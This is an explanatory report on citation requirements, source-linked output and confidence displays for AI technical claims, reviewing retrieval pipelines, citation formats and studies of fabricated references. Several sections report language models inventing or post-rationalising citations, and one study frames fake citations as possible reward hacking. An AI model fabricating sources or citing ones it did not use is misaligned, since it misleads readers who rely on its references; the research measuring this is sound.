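# Citation requirements, source links and confidence displays as controls on technical claims made by AI

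## What it means to require a source for a technical claim

AI systems that write text produce large numbers of technical claims, which are statements of fact that someone can check, such as a measurement, a specification, a mechanism or a research finding. Checking them is slow. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research agent that writes a fluent scientific report in minutes, and a reader who must then trace which passage supports which sentence. Three controls are meant to help that reader. A citation requirement is a rule that a technical claim must come with a named source that a reader can find and check. Source-linked output is generated text in which the system links each passage to a specific document or part of one. A confidence display is any number, label, colour or bar that shows the user how confident the system is.

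### Four statements in one answer

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether an aluminium strap can replace a steel one that holds a steady pull of 10 kilonewtons. The system might answer that the alloy 6061-T6 has a yield strength (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently) of 276 megapascals, and that welding weakens the alloy near the joint because the heat undoes the treatment that hardened it. It might then calculate that a strap 20 mm wide and 5 mm thick would carry a stress of 100 megapascals, which gives a safety factor of 2.76, and recommend using the aluminium strap and bolting it on instead of welding it.

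The yield strength needs a source because the engineer cannot calculate it and will never see the samples on which it was measured. A good source also shows whether 276 is a typical value or a guaranteed minimum.

The claim about welding also needs a source, and here a bad citation is easier to miss. Retrieval software commonly ranks documents by similarity of content. Rasheed and colleagues explain that a search on the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom will return papers that mention both, including papers that refute the claim. A search on the welding claim could likewise return a study of welded 6061 that discusses strength throughout but attributes the loss of strength to something other than heat.

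An engineer can check the division of a 10,000-newton load by a 100-square-millimetre cross-section by redoing it, so the division needs no citation. The load and cross-section figures do need sources, as do any unstated assumptions. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three film run times, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, which add up to 558. To conclude that this is the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions.

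The recommendation is advice, so no document can establish it, but it relies on facts that do need sources. The Center for Evidence-Based Management, or CEBMa (2026), publishes rules that people can paste into an AI assistant's settings, and one of them tells the assistant to keep what research shows separate from its own advice. That separation is useful for the strap, which needs holes for its bolts. An 8 mm hole leaves only 12 mm of the width to carry the load, so the stress rises to about 167 megapascals and the safety factor drops to about 1.7. Even if every citation in the answer were correct, the advice would still rest on a calculation for a strap without holes.

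### What the rule has to specify

Wikipedia's verifiability policy is probably the most fully worked-out citation requirement in daily use. It was written for human editors, and some parts apply to AI systems better than others.

The workable unit for a source requirement is a single claim with enough context to stand alone. Sentences are easy for software to find, but one sentence can hold several claims, so the audit of Reddit's AI search feature in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) splits answers into single claims before checking them. Judging a whole answer at once is even worse, because a polished answer can mix supported and unsupported claims, and *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that one verdict cannot separate them. However, claims lose context when they are split. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a reader cannot check "He was 25 years old" without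 knowing that it refers to George Harrison's age when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Similarly, a reader cannot check "The safety factor is 2.76" without the load, the dimensions and the alloy.

The rule also has to specify which sentences a citation covers, because the same answer can pass under one convention and fail under another. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI research agents, let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it. In its main analysis, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on clinical questions, credited a citation only to the nearest claim sentence.

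Wikipedia's verifiability policy favours published, independent sources with a reputation for fact-checking, excludes most self-published material, and requires several high-quality sources for an exceptional claim. These criteria don't fit engineering well, because a manufacturer's data sheet is not independent but is often the best source for the specification of the manufacturer's own part. The policy makes an exception of this kind for what publishers write about themselves. A rule for technical claims would work better if it matched kinds of source to kinds of claim instead of keeping one approved list.

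A rule can also require a citation to identify where in the source the support appears. Citing a 400-page handbook satisfies a rule that demands only "a source", but finding the relevant passage can take the reader hours. Under Wikipedia's policy, a citation should ideally include page numbers. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring the burden of checking directly, as the average number of minutes an expert takes to verify a claim from its evidence trail and cited sources.

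The most precise way to point to a source is to quote it exactly, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well such quotes support a model's claims. They asked 14 models to answer 222 synthetic questions from four clinical guidelines and to give a word-for-word quote for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% and partially supported nearly all the others. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the supported share rose to 85.1%. Much of the evidence was therefore in those sections, but the model had quoted too little of it. A rule that requires a citation to a specific passage should also require enough quoted text to support the whole claim.

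A source supports a claim, as the term is used here, when the cited text, read alone, is enough to establish the claim. Rashkin and colleagues test this by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s is the claim. If the claim is that 6061-T6 aluminum has a yield strength of 276 megapascals, a data sheet that lists that value for 6061-T6 passes. A sheet that gives the yield strength of the same alloy after a different heat treatment fails, even if the page looks similar.

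Wikipedia's policy requires the information to be explicit in the source and forbids editors from combining sources to advance a new position. Rashkin and colleagues are less strict and allow some reasoning across passages, including arithmetic. Their approach suits technical work better, provided the system shows its working. Zhang and colleagues also use the label "partially supported", which is right for a claim that explains why welded joints are weaker when the cited paper confirms only that they are.

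Exemptions for common knowledge are harder to apply to AI answers. Wikipedia's policy is that all material must be verifiable, but it requires an inline citation only for quotations, contentious material about living or recently deceased people, and material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. This works on a public page because any editor can object for years afterwards, but an AI answer may have only one reader, who acts on it within a minute.

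Requiring a citation for everything also causes problems. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) shows an answer to the question of how long a character named Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but not for "three months". It still does well on a simple count of citations. A sensible exemption for technical answers would cover definitions and facts the user supplied, such as a force of 10 kilonewtons, but never a number on which the conclusion depends.

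Finally, the system needs an instruction for when it finds no source. It can abstain from the whole question, omit the claim, or keep the claim and label it. Wikipedia editors use both removal and the "citation needed" tag. CEBMa's rules require the assistant to admit that it cannot name a real source, which at least rules out inventing one, a practice that courts have penalised. Omission is the riskiest option in a technical answer because the reader cannot see it. If the answer omits the sentence about welding, the engineer sees an ample safety factor and no reason to avoid a weld.

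Labelling looks better, as long as the label reads "no source found" and readers don't take it to mean "false". *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that traces numbers in AI-written papers back to the files behind them. Of the claims the software could not verify, human annotators judged 57% traceable in one sample and 72% in another.

### Four questions about a citation

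A citation that formally meets the requirement can still fail in four ways. The source may not exist, it may not support the claim, the system may not have used it, or it may be unreliable.

Whether a source exists is the easiest thing to check. Looking up a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a work or page that never existed, is usually enough to expose it. Software tends to test whether the link works instead, which can give a different result. The link test that Onweller and colleagues ran, for example, counts a page behind a paywall as a failure, though the page exists. A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the claim. For the leading commercial models in their study, links worked more than 94% of the time, but the linked page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

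*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether the cited evidence entails it. For example, the figure of 276 megapascals may be right even if the citation leads to a page about another alloy.

Rasheed and colleagues propose two ratios to prevent a few good citations from concealing many uncited claims. Coverage is the share of all claims that have a complete path back to a source. Soundness is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim (above a chosen threshold). A system that makes ten claims and cites only one, flawlessly, scores 100% on soundness but 10% on coverage, so enforcing soundness alone would reward citing less.

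Whether the system used the source is a question of provenance, meaning whether the claim came from retrieved text or from the model's memory. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory, then finds a document that agrees and cites it. This is a post-rationalised citation, which supports the claim but played no part in producing it. On the page, it looks identical to a citation of a source the model used. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that on questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one in seven citations named a source the model had not used.

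When a system answers from memory and cites a source that happens to agree, a reader who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany can still check the cited passage. But the citation doesn't show that the system relied on the source. If the system recalled a yield strength from memory and the data sheet matched, the engineer has no grounds for thinking that the system would have followed a data sheet that disagreed.

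Reliability is the quality of the source itself. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their test, and Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can correctly cite a document that contains false information. If a data sheet has a misprint, a claim that repeats it is wrong even though the data sheet exists, supports the claim, and may well be what the system used.

The questions are not fully independent, since a source that does not exist fails all of them, but most other combinations of answers can occur. Wallat and colleagues even include the case of a document that the system drew on but that does not contain the statement.

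### When there is nothing to cite

Requiring a source assumes that somebody has already published the claim. A system that proves a new theorem or runs a new experiment has no earlier source to cite, and citing its own write-up would only show where the claim appeared. The reader needs a repeatable check, such as a calculation, a program run or a computer-checked proof.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A citation requirement could not have caught the error, because it was in the new reasoning.

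About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. That is only weak evidence for the code's value, because more than half of all the papers lacked it and the three shared a single error. The better argument is that Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, and anyone with the files can rerun the check.

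The reader still has to check what the code proves. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and the computer confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but it does not compare the statement with the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it could pass.

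Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves the paper's Corollary 5.4 instead. To know whether the code supports a claim, a reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text.

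Repeating a check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

When an AI agent reports a number from a program it ran, the source is the run itself, so the reader has to know which run produced the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in AI-written papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed values, so it is nearly useless as a test. To check a number properly, the reader needs the code, the inputs and a pointer from the number to its run. Even then,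 a match confirms only that the records contain the result, and the experiment may still be badly designed.

The strap calculation is one line of division that an engineer can repeat. With that line written out, the engineer would see that the system used the full 20 mm of width and left out the bolt hole.

### Confidence displays

Unlike a citation, a confidence display doesn't give the reader a way to check the claim. If the system had printed "94% sure" beside the yield strength without a citation, the engineer would have had no source to open and could only have relied on the score as a summary of the system's reliability. Whether a score deserves that trust depends on its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of such claims that prove correct. Under CEBMa's rules, assistants should express doubt in words and withhold overly precise probabilities unless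 reliable evidence supports them. Scores are still appealing because they take a second to read and a system can attach one to any claim, even one for which it found no source.

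## How systems attach sources to generated text

A system can attach a citation to a claim, such as the yield strength of 6061-T6 aluminum, in four ways. The citations look the same, but each method rules out different errors. The model may recall a reference from its training, or it may fetch documents and write citation markers as it answers. The system may instead finish the answer and then search for matching sources, or allow the model to cite only exact passages from documents an engineer supplied.

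Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on the subject. They counted 126 approaches that give the model outside documents and 25 that rely on what it learned in training. Of the 126, 58% retrieve documents before the model writes, 18% look for sources afterwards, 20% work from documents in the user's prompt, and 4% search while the model is writing.

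### Recalling a reference from memory

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among likely continuations, and it produces references the same way. If asked for a source on welded 6061 aluminum, a model without access to documents may give the title of a real paper, or it may combine a real researcher's name with a plausible but invented title. This method guarantees nothing about a reference, including whether the cited work exists.

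Software can guarantee that a cited document exists by restricting which titles the model can write. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model can complete a citation only with a title from a fixed list of documents in its training collection. The list doesn't help the model choose the right title, so the model may cite a real document that doesn't contain the claim where it would otherwise have invented a source. This error is harder for readers to detect than a fabricated citation, because they have to open and read the document.

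### Retrieving documents and writing markers

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, explains how to get the model to cite these documents. The developer gives each source a short label, such as "file1", and instructs the model to write that label between special characters after the sentence the source supports. A program then finds these markers and turns them into links.

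The developer also chooses how large a citable piece should be. OpenAI recommends blocks, such as single contract paragraphs, for most systems. Citing a whole document is imprecise, and line ranges are harder for the model to cite correctly.

The model writes only a label and the software looks up the address, so the model cannot invent a web address. This holds only if the software rejects labels that match no source. OpenAI suggests prompting the model never to invent a label, but a model can fail to follow an instruction. The design also does not ensure that the labelled source supports the sentence, or that the model drew the sentence from it.

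### Answering first and matching sources afterwards

A system can also let the model write the whole answer first, then split it into sentences and search a collection for the passage that best matches each one. The sources are real and the passages exact, because the software copies both from the collection. However, the search nearly always returns a passage, even when none supports the sentence. Every supporting citation is also post-rationalised, because the system finds the source only after the model has written the claim.

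Google's search feature for its Gemini models seems to combine the two orders. It searches first, and the model writes with the results in its input. But in *Hallucinated grounding references*, a thread on Google's developer forum, ivan_b reports that Google's AI Studio inserts the links only after the answer is complete.

Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* describes a record that connects an answer to its sources through two main lists. One list, `groundingChunks`, contains the sources. The other, `groundingSupports`, contains segments of the answer, each with its start and end positions and the index numbers of its sources. Suppose the answer is "6061-T6 has a yield strength of 276 MPa. Welding weakens it near the joint." The source list might contain a data sheet at index 0 and an article on welding at index 1. One support entry would link positions 0 to 40 to index 0, and another would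 link positions 41 to 75 to index 1. The record also has a field for confidence scores, which Google leaves empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

For a web page, the source entry holds an address, a title and a domain, but no passage. The record therefore shows which sentence of the answer has a source, but not where in the source the evidence is. An engineer who follows the link to a 60-page data sheet still has to search it for the relevant number. Entries for documents in a developer's own collection can include the retrieved text.

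A newer Gemini interface drops the separate source list and attaches each web address directly to the answer, along with the start and end positions of the text it covers. Programs no longer have to join two lists by index, which removes one possible source of error. Each link still leads to a whole page.

Neither format guarantees a correct match between text and source. In *Vertex AI Gemini w/ Google Grounding inaccurate segment citations*, a developer describes requesting a table of prescription drugs and getting citations that mostly belonged to other drugs in the table. Cells with identical wording all pointed to the same source. The developer found the same errors in the raw data, so the display had not caused them. A table of alloys with "good weldability" in several rows could fail in the same way.

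### Restricting citations to exact passages

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that cites passages when a model answers questions about documents the developer supplies. The software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. Developers who want different units can supply their own blocks, which the software does not split further. The answer comes back in pieces, and each piece that makes a claim can have a list of citations. Each citation contains the quoted text, the document's number and a location, which is a character range for plain text, a page range for a PDF or a block range for custom content.

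The model writes a citation in an internal format, and software converts it into a location and retrieves the text there, so the model doesn't type out the quotation itself. Anthropic states in a tutorial that its citation feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. An engineer who supplies a data sheet can therefore rely on a sentence quoted from it actually being there.

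The feature does not guarantee that the cited sentence supports the claim. A model could cite a real sentence about 6061-T4, the same alloy after a different heat treatment, for a claim about 6061-T6. The feature also does not guarantee that a claim will have a citation. Anthropic warns developers who extract data fields that a field may come back without a value or without a citation, and that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none.

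Some information can also shape an answer without being citable. Developers can attach a title and a context note to each document, which the model reads but cannot cite. If the context note included the fact that all the strengths in a data sheet are guaranteed minimums, the answer could repeat it, but the engineer would find no quotation for it.

When it launched the feature, Anthropic (2025) described the references as leading to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". But a valid location doesn't prove that Claude used the passage, because the model may still have answered from memory.

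### One question from search to screen

Errors can enter at every stage between a question and a displayed link. Suppose the engineer asks, "What is the yield strength of 6061-T6, and does welding reduce it?"

**Retrieval.** With Google's search tool, the model judges whether a search would help and writes the queries. A query that leaves out "T6" might return a data sheet for 6061-T4. The engineer would then get a link to the wrong heat treatment even if every later stage worked perfectly. If the model searched only for the effects of welding and generated the yield strength without looking it up, any link on the yield strength would lead to a page fetched for the welding search.

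Splitting a document into passages can separate a value from the information needed to interpret it. A data sheet may name an alloy in a heading and give its strength several rows below. If the software separates the two, the passage with the strength no longer identifies the alloy. In an early test of Anthropic's citation feature by the programmer Simon Willison, one quotation began by expressing relief "that this has changed completely", but left out the sentence that would explain "this". The feature also cannot cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text, so a strength that appears only in an image of a chart cannot have a citation.

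The model and the software have to use the same numbers for the same sources. A developer, ivan_b, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited sources 11 and 13 when the returned list stopped at 8, and guessed that the model had been given a longer list in a different order. If so, a reference to source 3 would do more harm than one to source 13, because it would lead to a real page, but the wrong one. Another developer reported in *Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite hallucinates grounding chunks* that they received index numbers for an empty source list.

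A program can also display the wrong pages if it misreads how a citation's range is numbered. Anthropic numbers characters from 0 and pages from 1, and in both cases the end of a range is the first position not included. A citation to page 5 therefore has a start of 5 and an end of 6, and a program that prints "pages 5–6" sends the engineer to an extra page that doesn't contain the cited text.

When generating an answer, the model has to write the correct source label after each cited sentence. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to treat a marker such as "[3]" as a generic placeholder, only weakly connected to the third document. If the input contains two similar data sheets, a model could copy a strength value from one and cite the other.

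The order of the documents also affects which ones a model cites. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested models on biomedical questions that each came with five relevant documents. The first two documents received 81.8% of the citations. If the best source on welding were fourth in the list, the model might well cite a weaker one that came earlier.

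A program then has to parse the generated text to find the citation markers. The sample program in OpenAI's guide looks for an opening character, the word "cite", one or more labels and a closing character. It checks that each label uses only permitted characters, but not that the source exists. If a developer copied the program without adding that check, it would accept "file9" from a model that had received only three files.

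If a citation is missing its closing character, the program reads on to the closing character of the next citation, finds ordinary text where it expects a label, and rejects the whole stretch as a citation. The answer loses both citations, including the one that the model wrote correctly. The program removes only the markers it recognises, so the damaged text stays in the answer.

In August 2026, a developer reported in *Streamed web_search citations leaking citation markers into text output* that answers from GPT-5.5 contained raw citation markers in the middle of the text. Another developer explained that the model had repeated the separator where it should have written the closing character. Correct citation data arrived alongside the damaged text, so a program could still display the links. In an earlier thread about GPT-5.2, *Unexpected citations from native web search calls*, someone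 apparently from OpenAI's support staff replied that no prompt change alone was confirmed to fix the problem.

**Display.** Finally, the software has to put each link in the right place. Google's sample code for the older Gemini format inserts links from the end of the answer backwards, so that one insertion doesn't shift the position of the next. *Issue with Inline Citations from Google Search Grounding* shows the code still misplacing links for a developer who asked about German football results. The first link, after a line containing "Düsseldorf", landed one character too late, and links after "Fürth" landed two characters too late.

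The likely cause is that Google measures positions in bytes, while the sample code counts characters. In the encoding named in the reference for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, "ü" takes two bytes, so each one shifts later links one character to the right. The programmer pokutuna (2025), in *2025/8/10 GeminiCLI の WebSearch Tool が挿入するマーカーの位置がおかしい*, traced misplaced markers in another Google tool to the same confusion and submitted a correction. Technical answers contain many such symbols. A "≥" takes three bytes, so several in one paragraph could move a link from the sentence on yield strength into the sentence on welding.

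Byte counting cannot explain every misplaced link. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Grounding Segments Indices Incorrect (with Google Search)*, pcolangelo found that most link positions lay beyond the end of the answer. Forum reports like these show that such failures occur, but not how often, and the companies may since have fixed some of them.

### Repairing quotations or constraining them

A system that must provide an exact quotation for each claim can either force the model to copy the source exactly or correct the quotation afterwards. Yeginbergen and colleagues compared the two methods in FullCite, a framework that requires a document label and a word-for-word quotation after every claim.

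In the constrained version, software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a label or a quotation. During a quotation, the software permits only tokens that continue a passage of the source. If the model gets stuck, the software starts again with more randomness in word choice, up to three times.

In the repaired version, the model writes freely and software then corrects quotations that are slightly wrong. The software scores each passage in the cited document by dividing the number of words it shares with the model's quotation by the number of distinct words in the two together. If the closest passage scores at least 0.7, that passage replaces the model's wording. Yeginbergen and colleagues call this "posthoc", but it differs from the answer-first design described earlier because the model has already chosen the document and drafted the quotation.

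The tests used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and three sets of questions: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 specialist fields). The location score measures how well the quotations match the reference evidence, and the fit score measures how close each quotation's meaning is to that of its claim. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model and questions | Location: prompt only | Location: repaired | Location: constrained | Fit: prompt only | Fit: repaired | Fit: constrained |
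|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ASQA | 12.8 | 61.9 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 6.2 | 24.2 | 17.4 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen, ExpertQA | 5.6 | 28.4 | 27.2 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemma, ASQA | 12.4 | 41.8 | 30.0 | 63.6 | 73.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemma, BioASQ | 28.8 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 76.1 |
| Gemma, ExpertQA | 16.0 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 68.0 |

Repair was better than constraint at locating evidence in all six comparisons, although the difference was negligible for Gemma on BioASQ. Both did much better than a prompt alone, except for Gemma on BioASQ, where the prompt alone did best.

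Yeginbergen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which fit gets worse as location improves. This holds for Qwen, whose fit fell on all three sets of questions, by as much as 11 points. But Gemma's fit rose on two sets and barely changed on the third, so the trade-off may depend on the model.

The fit score is also a weak measure of support because, as with similarity search, a passage that contradicts a claim can still score well. Yeginbergen and colleagues add that a model that writes a claim and its quotation together is likely to make them sound alike. Some of the drop in Qwen's fit score may therefore come from replacing quotations that resembled the claim with actual text from the source. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the citations supported the claims, the repaired version received the highest average scores.

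The researchers also tested a true answer-first system. It had the best location score on ASQA, 75.1, but ASQA supplies an average of only 1.6 documents per question, so there were few wrong documents to choose. On BioASQ, which supplies five, its score fell to 16.8.

Strict quotation rules also leave some questions unanswered. When every retry failed, FullCite replied that it could not answer from the documents, which happened about 40% of the time on ASQA. Such rules may be less necessary for larger models. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted exactly but often quoted too little to support the whole claim, a problem that enforcing exact copying would not fix.

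### Training models to cite

Developers used human feedback to train early systems to cite sources. OpenAI trained WebGPT (2021) to search the web and collect quotations for its answers, and DeepMind trained GopherCite (2022) to support its answers with word-for-word quotes. In 2023, the ALCE benchmark gave researchers a standard way to test citations, using a fixed prompt that contains documents and an instruction to cite them. Researchers still use ALCE, but models have changed a great deal since all three projects appeared.

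Many citation systems today rely on prompts alone, but Schreieder and colleagues found that 45% of the studies they surveyed trained a model, most often by fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). In a common method, a strong model writes answers with citations, software filters out the bad ones, and another model is trained on the rest. Companies also train models on particular citation marker formats. OpenAI advises developers to use markers similar to those in its models' training data, because unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors.

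Good examples don't necessarily teach a model what a marker refers to. Yu and colleagues tried to build the connection into the model. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. For the marker of document *i*, they replaced the usual embedding with the average of the embeddings of the document's own *N* tokens:

**c**ᵢ = (**e**₁ + **e**₂ + … + **e**_N) / N

The marker for a welding article therefore carries some information about welding. As the model writes, a small classifier predicts whether a citation should come next. If so, the system compares the model's current state with the average for each supplied document and cites the closest match, so it can't cite a document outside that set. On ALCE, the method improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% over the best earlier system and answer correctness by 17.4%.

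In Cite Pretrain, Huang and colleagues trained a model to cite documents from memory, without searching when it answers. They gave a unique title to each document in a collection of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. The simplest training method put the title at the end of the document so that the model would associate the two, but this worked poorly. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the citations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were correct.

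The better method, active indexing, turns the documents into training exercises. Some name a title and ask about facts in that document. Others ask for an answer that combines several documents and cites the title behind each fact. The exercises came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original collection. After this training, 32.6% of the model's citations on the scientific questions were correct, the highest share on any of the four sets of questions.

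A separate test on the fictional documents helps explain the difference. Repeating the simple training helped the model recognise documents but not cite them. Its success at naming the title of a complete document rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, while its success at naming the source of an answer it had just written fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, it succeeded 95.2% of the time on complete documents and 54.2% on its own answers.

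Huang and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 cited no correct sources on the scientific questions, even though its answers scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy. This comparison is limited because GPT-4.1 had no training on the collection's titles and the researchers could not restrict it to the list. It also cited no correct sources on the web-page questions, but a language model had made up some of those titles for pages that lacked good ones, so GPT-4.1 could hardly have recalled them.

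Even with active indexing, about two-thirds of the citations on the scientific questions were wrong by the researchers' measure. That measure is somewhat harsh, because it accepts only one document per question when others might also contain the answer. But an engineer still could not rely on such a system alone for a yield strength. It looks more useful as a backup for search. When Huang and colleagues supplied poor search results, the model that cited from memory did better than one that relied on those results, but it did worse when the results were good. Systems that combined memory and search generally did best.

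## Prompted tests of whether cited sources exist

Researchers measure how often AI systems cite sources that don't exist by prompting them for citations and looking up each one. The results depend heavily on whether the system can search. They also depend on how researchers decide that a source doesn't exist, because a lookup can miss a real source if the citation garbles its title or the page has gone offline.

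### Ten models citing from memory

In one of the largest tests, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models without search for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers and others for recent advances, and each prompt ran three times. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers, but also to cite only papers they were confident existed.

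Software compared 69,557 citations from ten AI models with three databases of scholarly papers. It scored each match from 0 to 100, mostly on the title, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. By this measure, fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate for Haiku 4.5's predecessor, Haiku 3.5, was 48.8%. Of the four fields, structural engineering had the highest rate, at 50.1%, and AI research had the lowest, at 26.6%.

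Many of these "fabrications" were garbled references to real papers. Of the citations that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations in that range, it found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the overall fabrication rate from about 42% to 17% and narrows the range across models to 9.3–23.8%. These lower figures are probably closer to the share of cited papers that don't exist.

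But even the higher figures may understate how often models fabricate citations when recalling them from memory. Naser reports fabrication rates of 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for influential ones, but 42% overall. The overall rate can be lower than both only if it includes other citations. These most likely come from a separate task in the same study, in which models picked five papers from a supplied list and had little opportunity to invent any.

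Naser also found that agreement between models is a good sign that a paper exists. Titles that only one model gave matched a database entry 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles that two models gave and 95.6% for three or more. Different models tend to invent different references, but several may cite the same famous paper.

An engineer would gain less from this filter than the jump from 16.5% to 95.6% suggests. The 16.5% covers only titles that no other model gave, whereas about 58% of all citations matched a database. If the total includes the supplied lists, they would also inflate the apparent benefit of agreement, because every model chose from the same real papers. Asking one model the same question three times is a cheaper filter. References that appeared at least twice matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once.

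Both filters favour famous papers, which models cite most accurately. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computing topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were for real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. References to more heavily cited papers were more accurate, and became nearly word-perfect at around 1,200 citations. The best source on welded 6061 aluminum may have only a few dozen citations, so a filter based on agreement could easily discard it.

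### Whether the request causes the fabrication

Naser concludes that models fabricate citations because users ask for them, based on a control test in which the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions on the same topics. However, the control prompts told the models not to cite papers, authors or references. The result shows that the models followed this instruction, but it doesn't show what they would do if the prompt didn't mention citations.

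In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) ran a better test, using 900 questions about US court cases, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation. Twelve openly available models answered each question without search under four prompts. One prompt added nothing to the question, one asked for at least two citations, one asked for a longer answer, and one stated that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

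Nine of the models had gone through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For these nine, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 34% with the plain question to 74% when the prompt asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer raised it to only about 45%, so length explains little of the increase. Part of the increase came from the models citing more works per answer, which gave them more chances to invent one.

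Asking for citations therefore increases fabrication, at least in these models, which are older and smaller than today's leading ones. But fabrication doesn't require an explicit request. About two-thirds of answers to the plain questions included a citation, although the questions may have called for a source. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but didn't test this by varying the reward, and the models may just have been following instructions.

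Requiring a citation for every claim is therefore likely to produce more false citations from a system with no retrieval. The model cannot look up sources, and the rule does not allow it to leave a claim uncited. Setting a minimum number of citations, like the eight papers in Naser's prompt, makes this worse. The share of answers with any citation fell to 32% when Naboulsi's fourth prompt allowed the models to express uncertainty, which supports accepting "no source found" in place of a citation. A requirement to cite every claim is better suited to a system that can search.

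### Newer models and the option to decline

Some newer models decline to supply a reference even without a special prompt. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without searching. The researchers then searched four databases for each title given and reviewed possible matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper they could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

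Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. When it did give one, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and had a fabrication rate of only 13.0%, so Opus 4.8's low overall rate came from declining often. Declining is still useful to readers who would otherwise have to search for an invented paper.

Models that named real papers often got the details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 cited a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses, but the title, identifier, journal, year and authors were all correct in only 54.6%, the best result of any model. The most common mistake was to name the first author correctly and invent the others.

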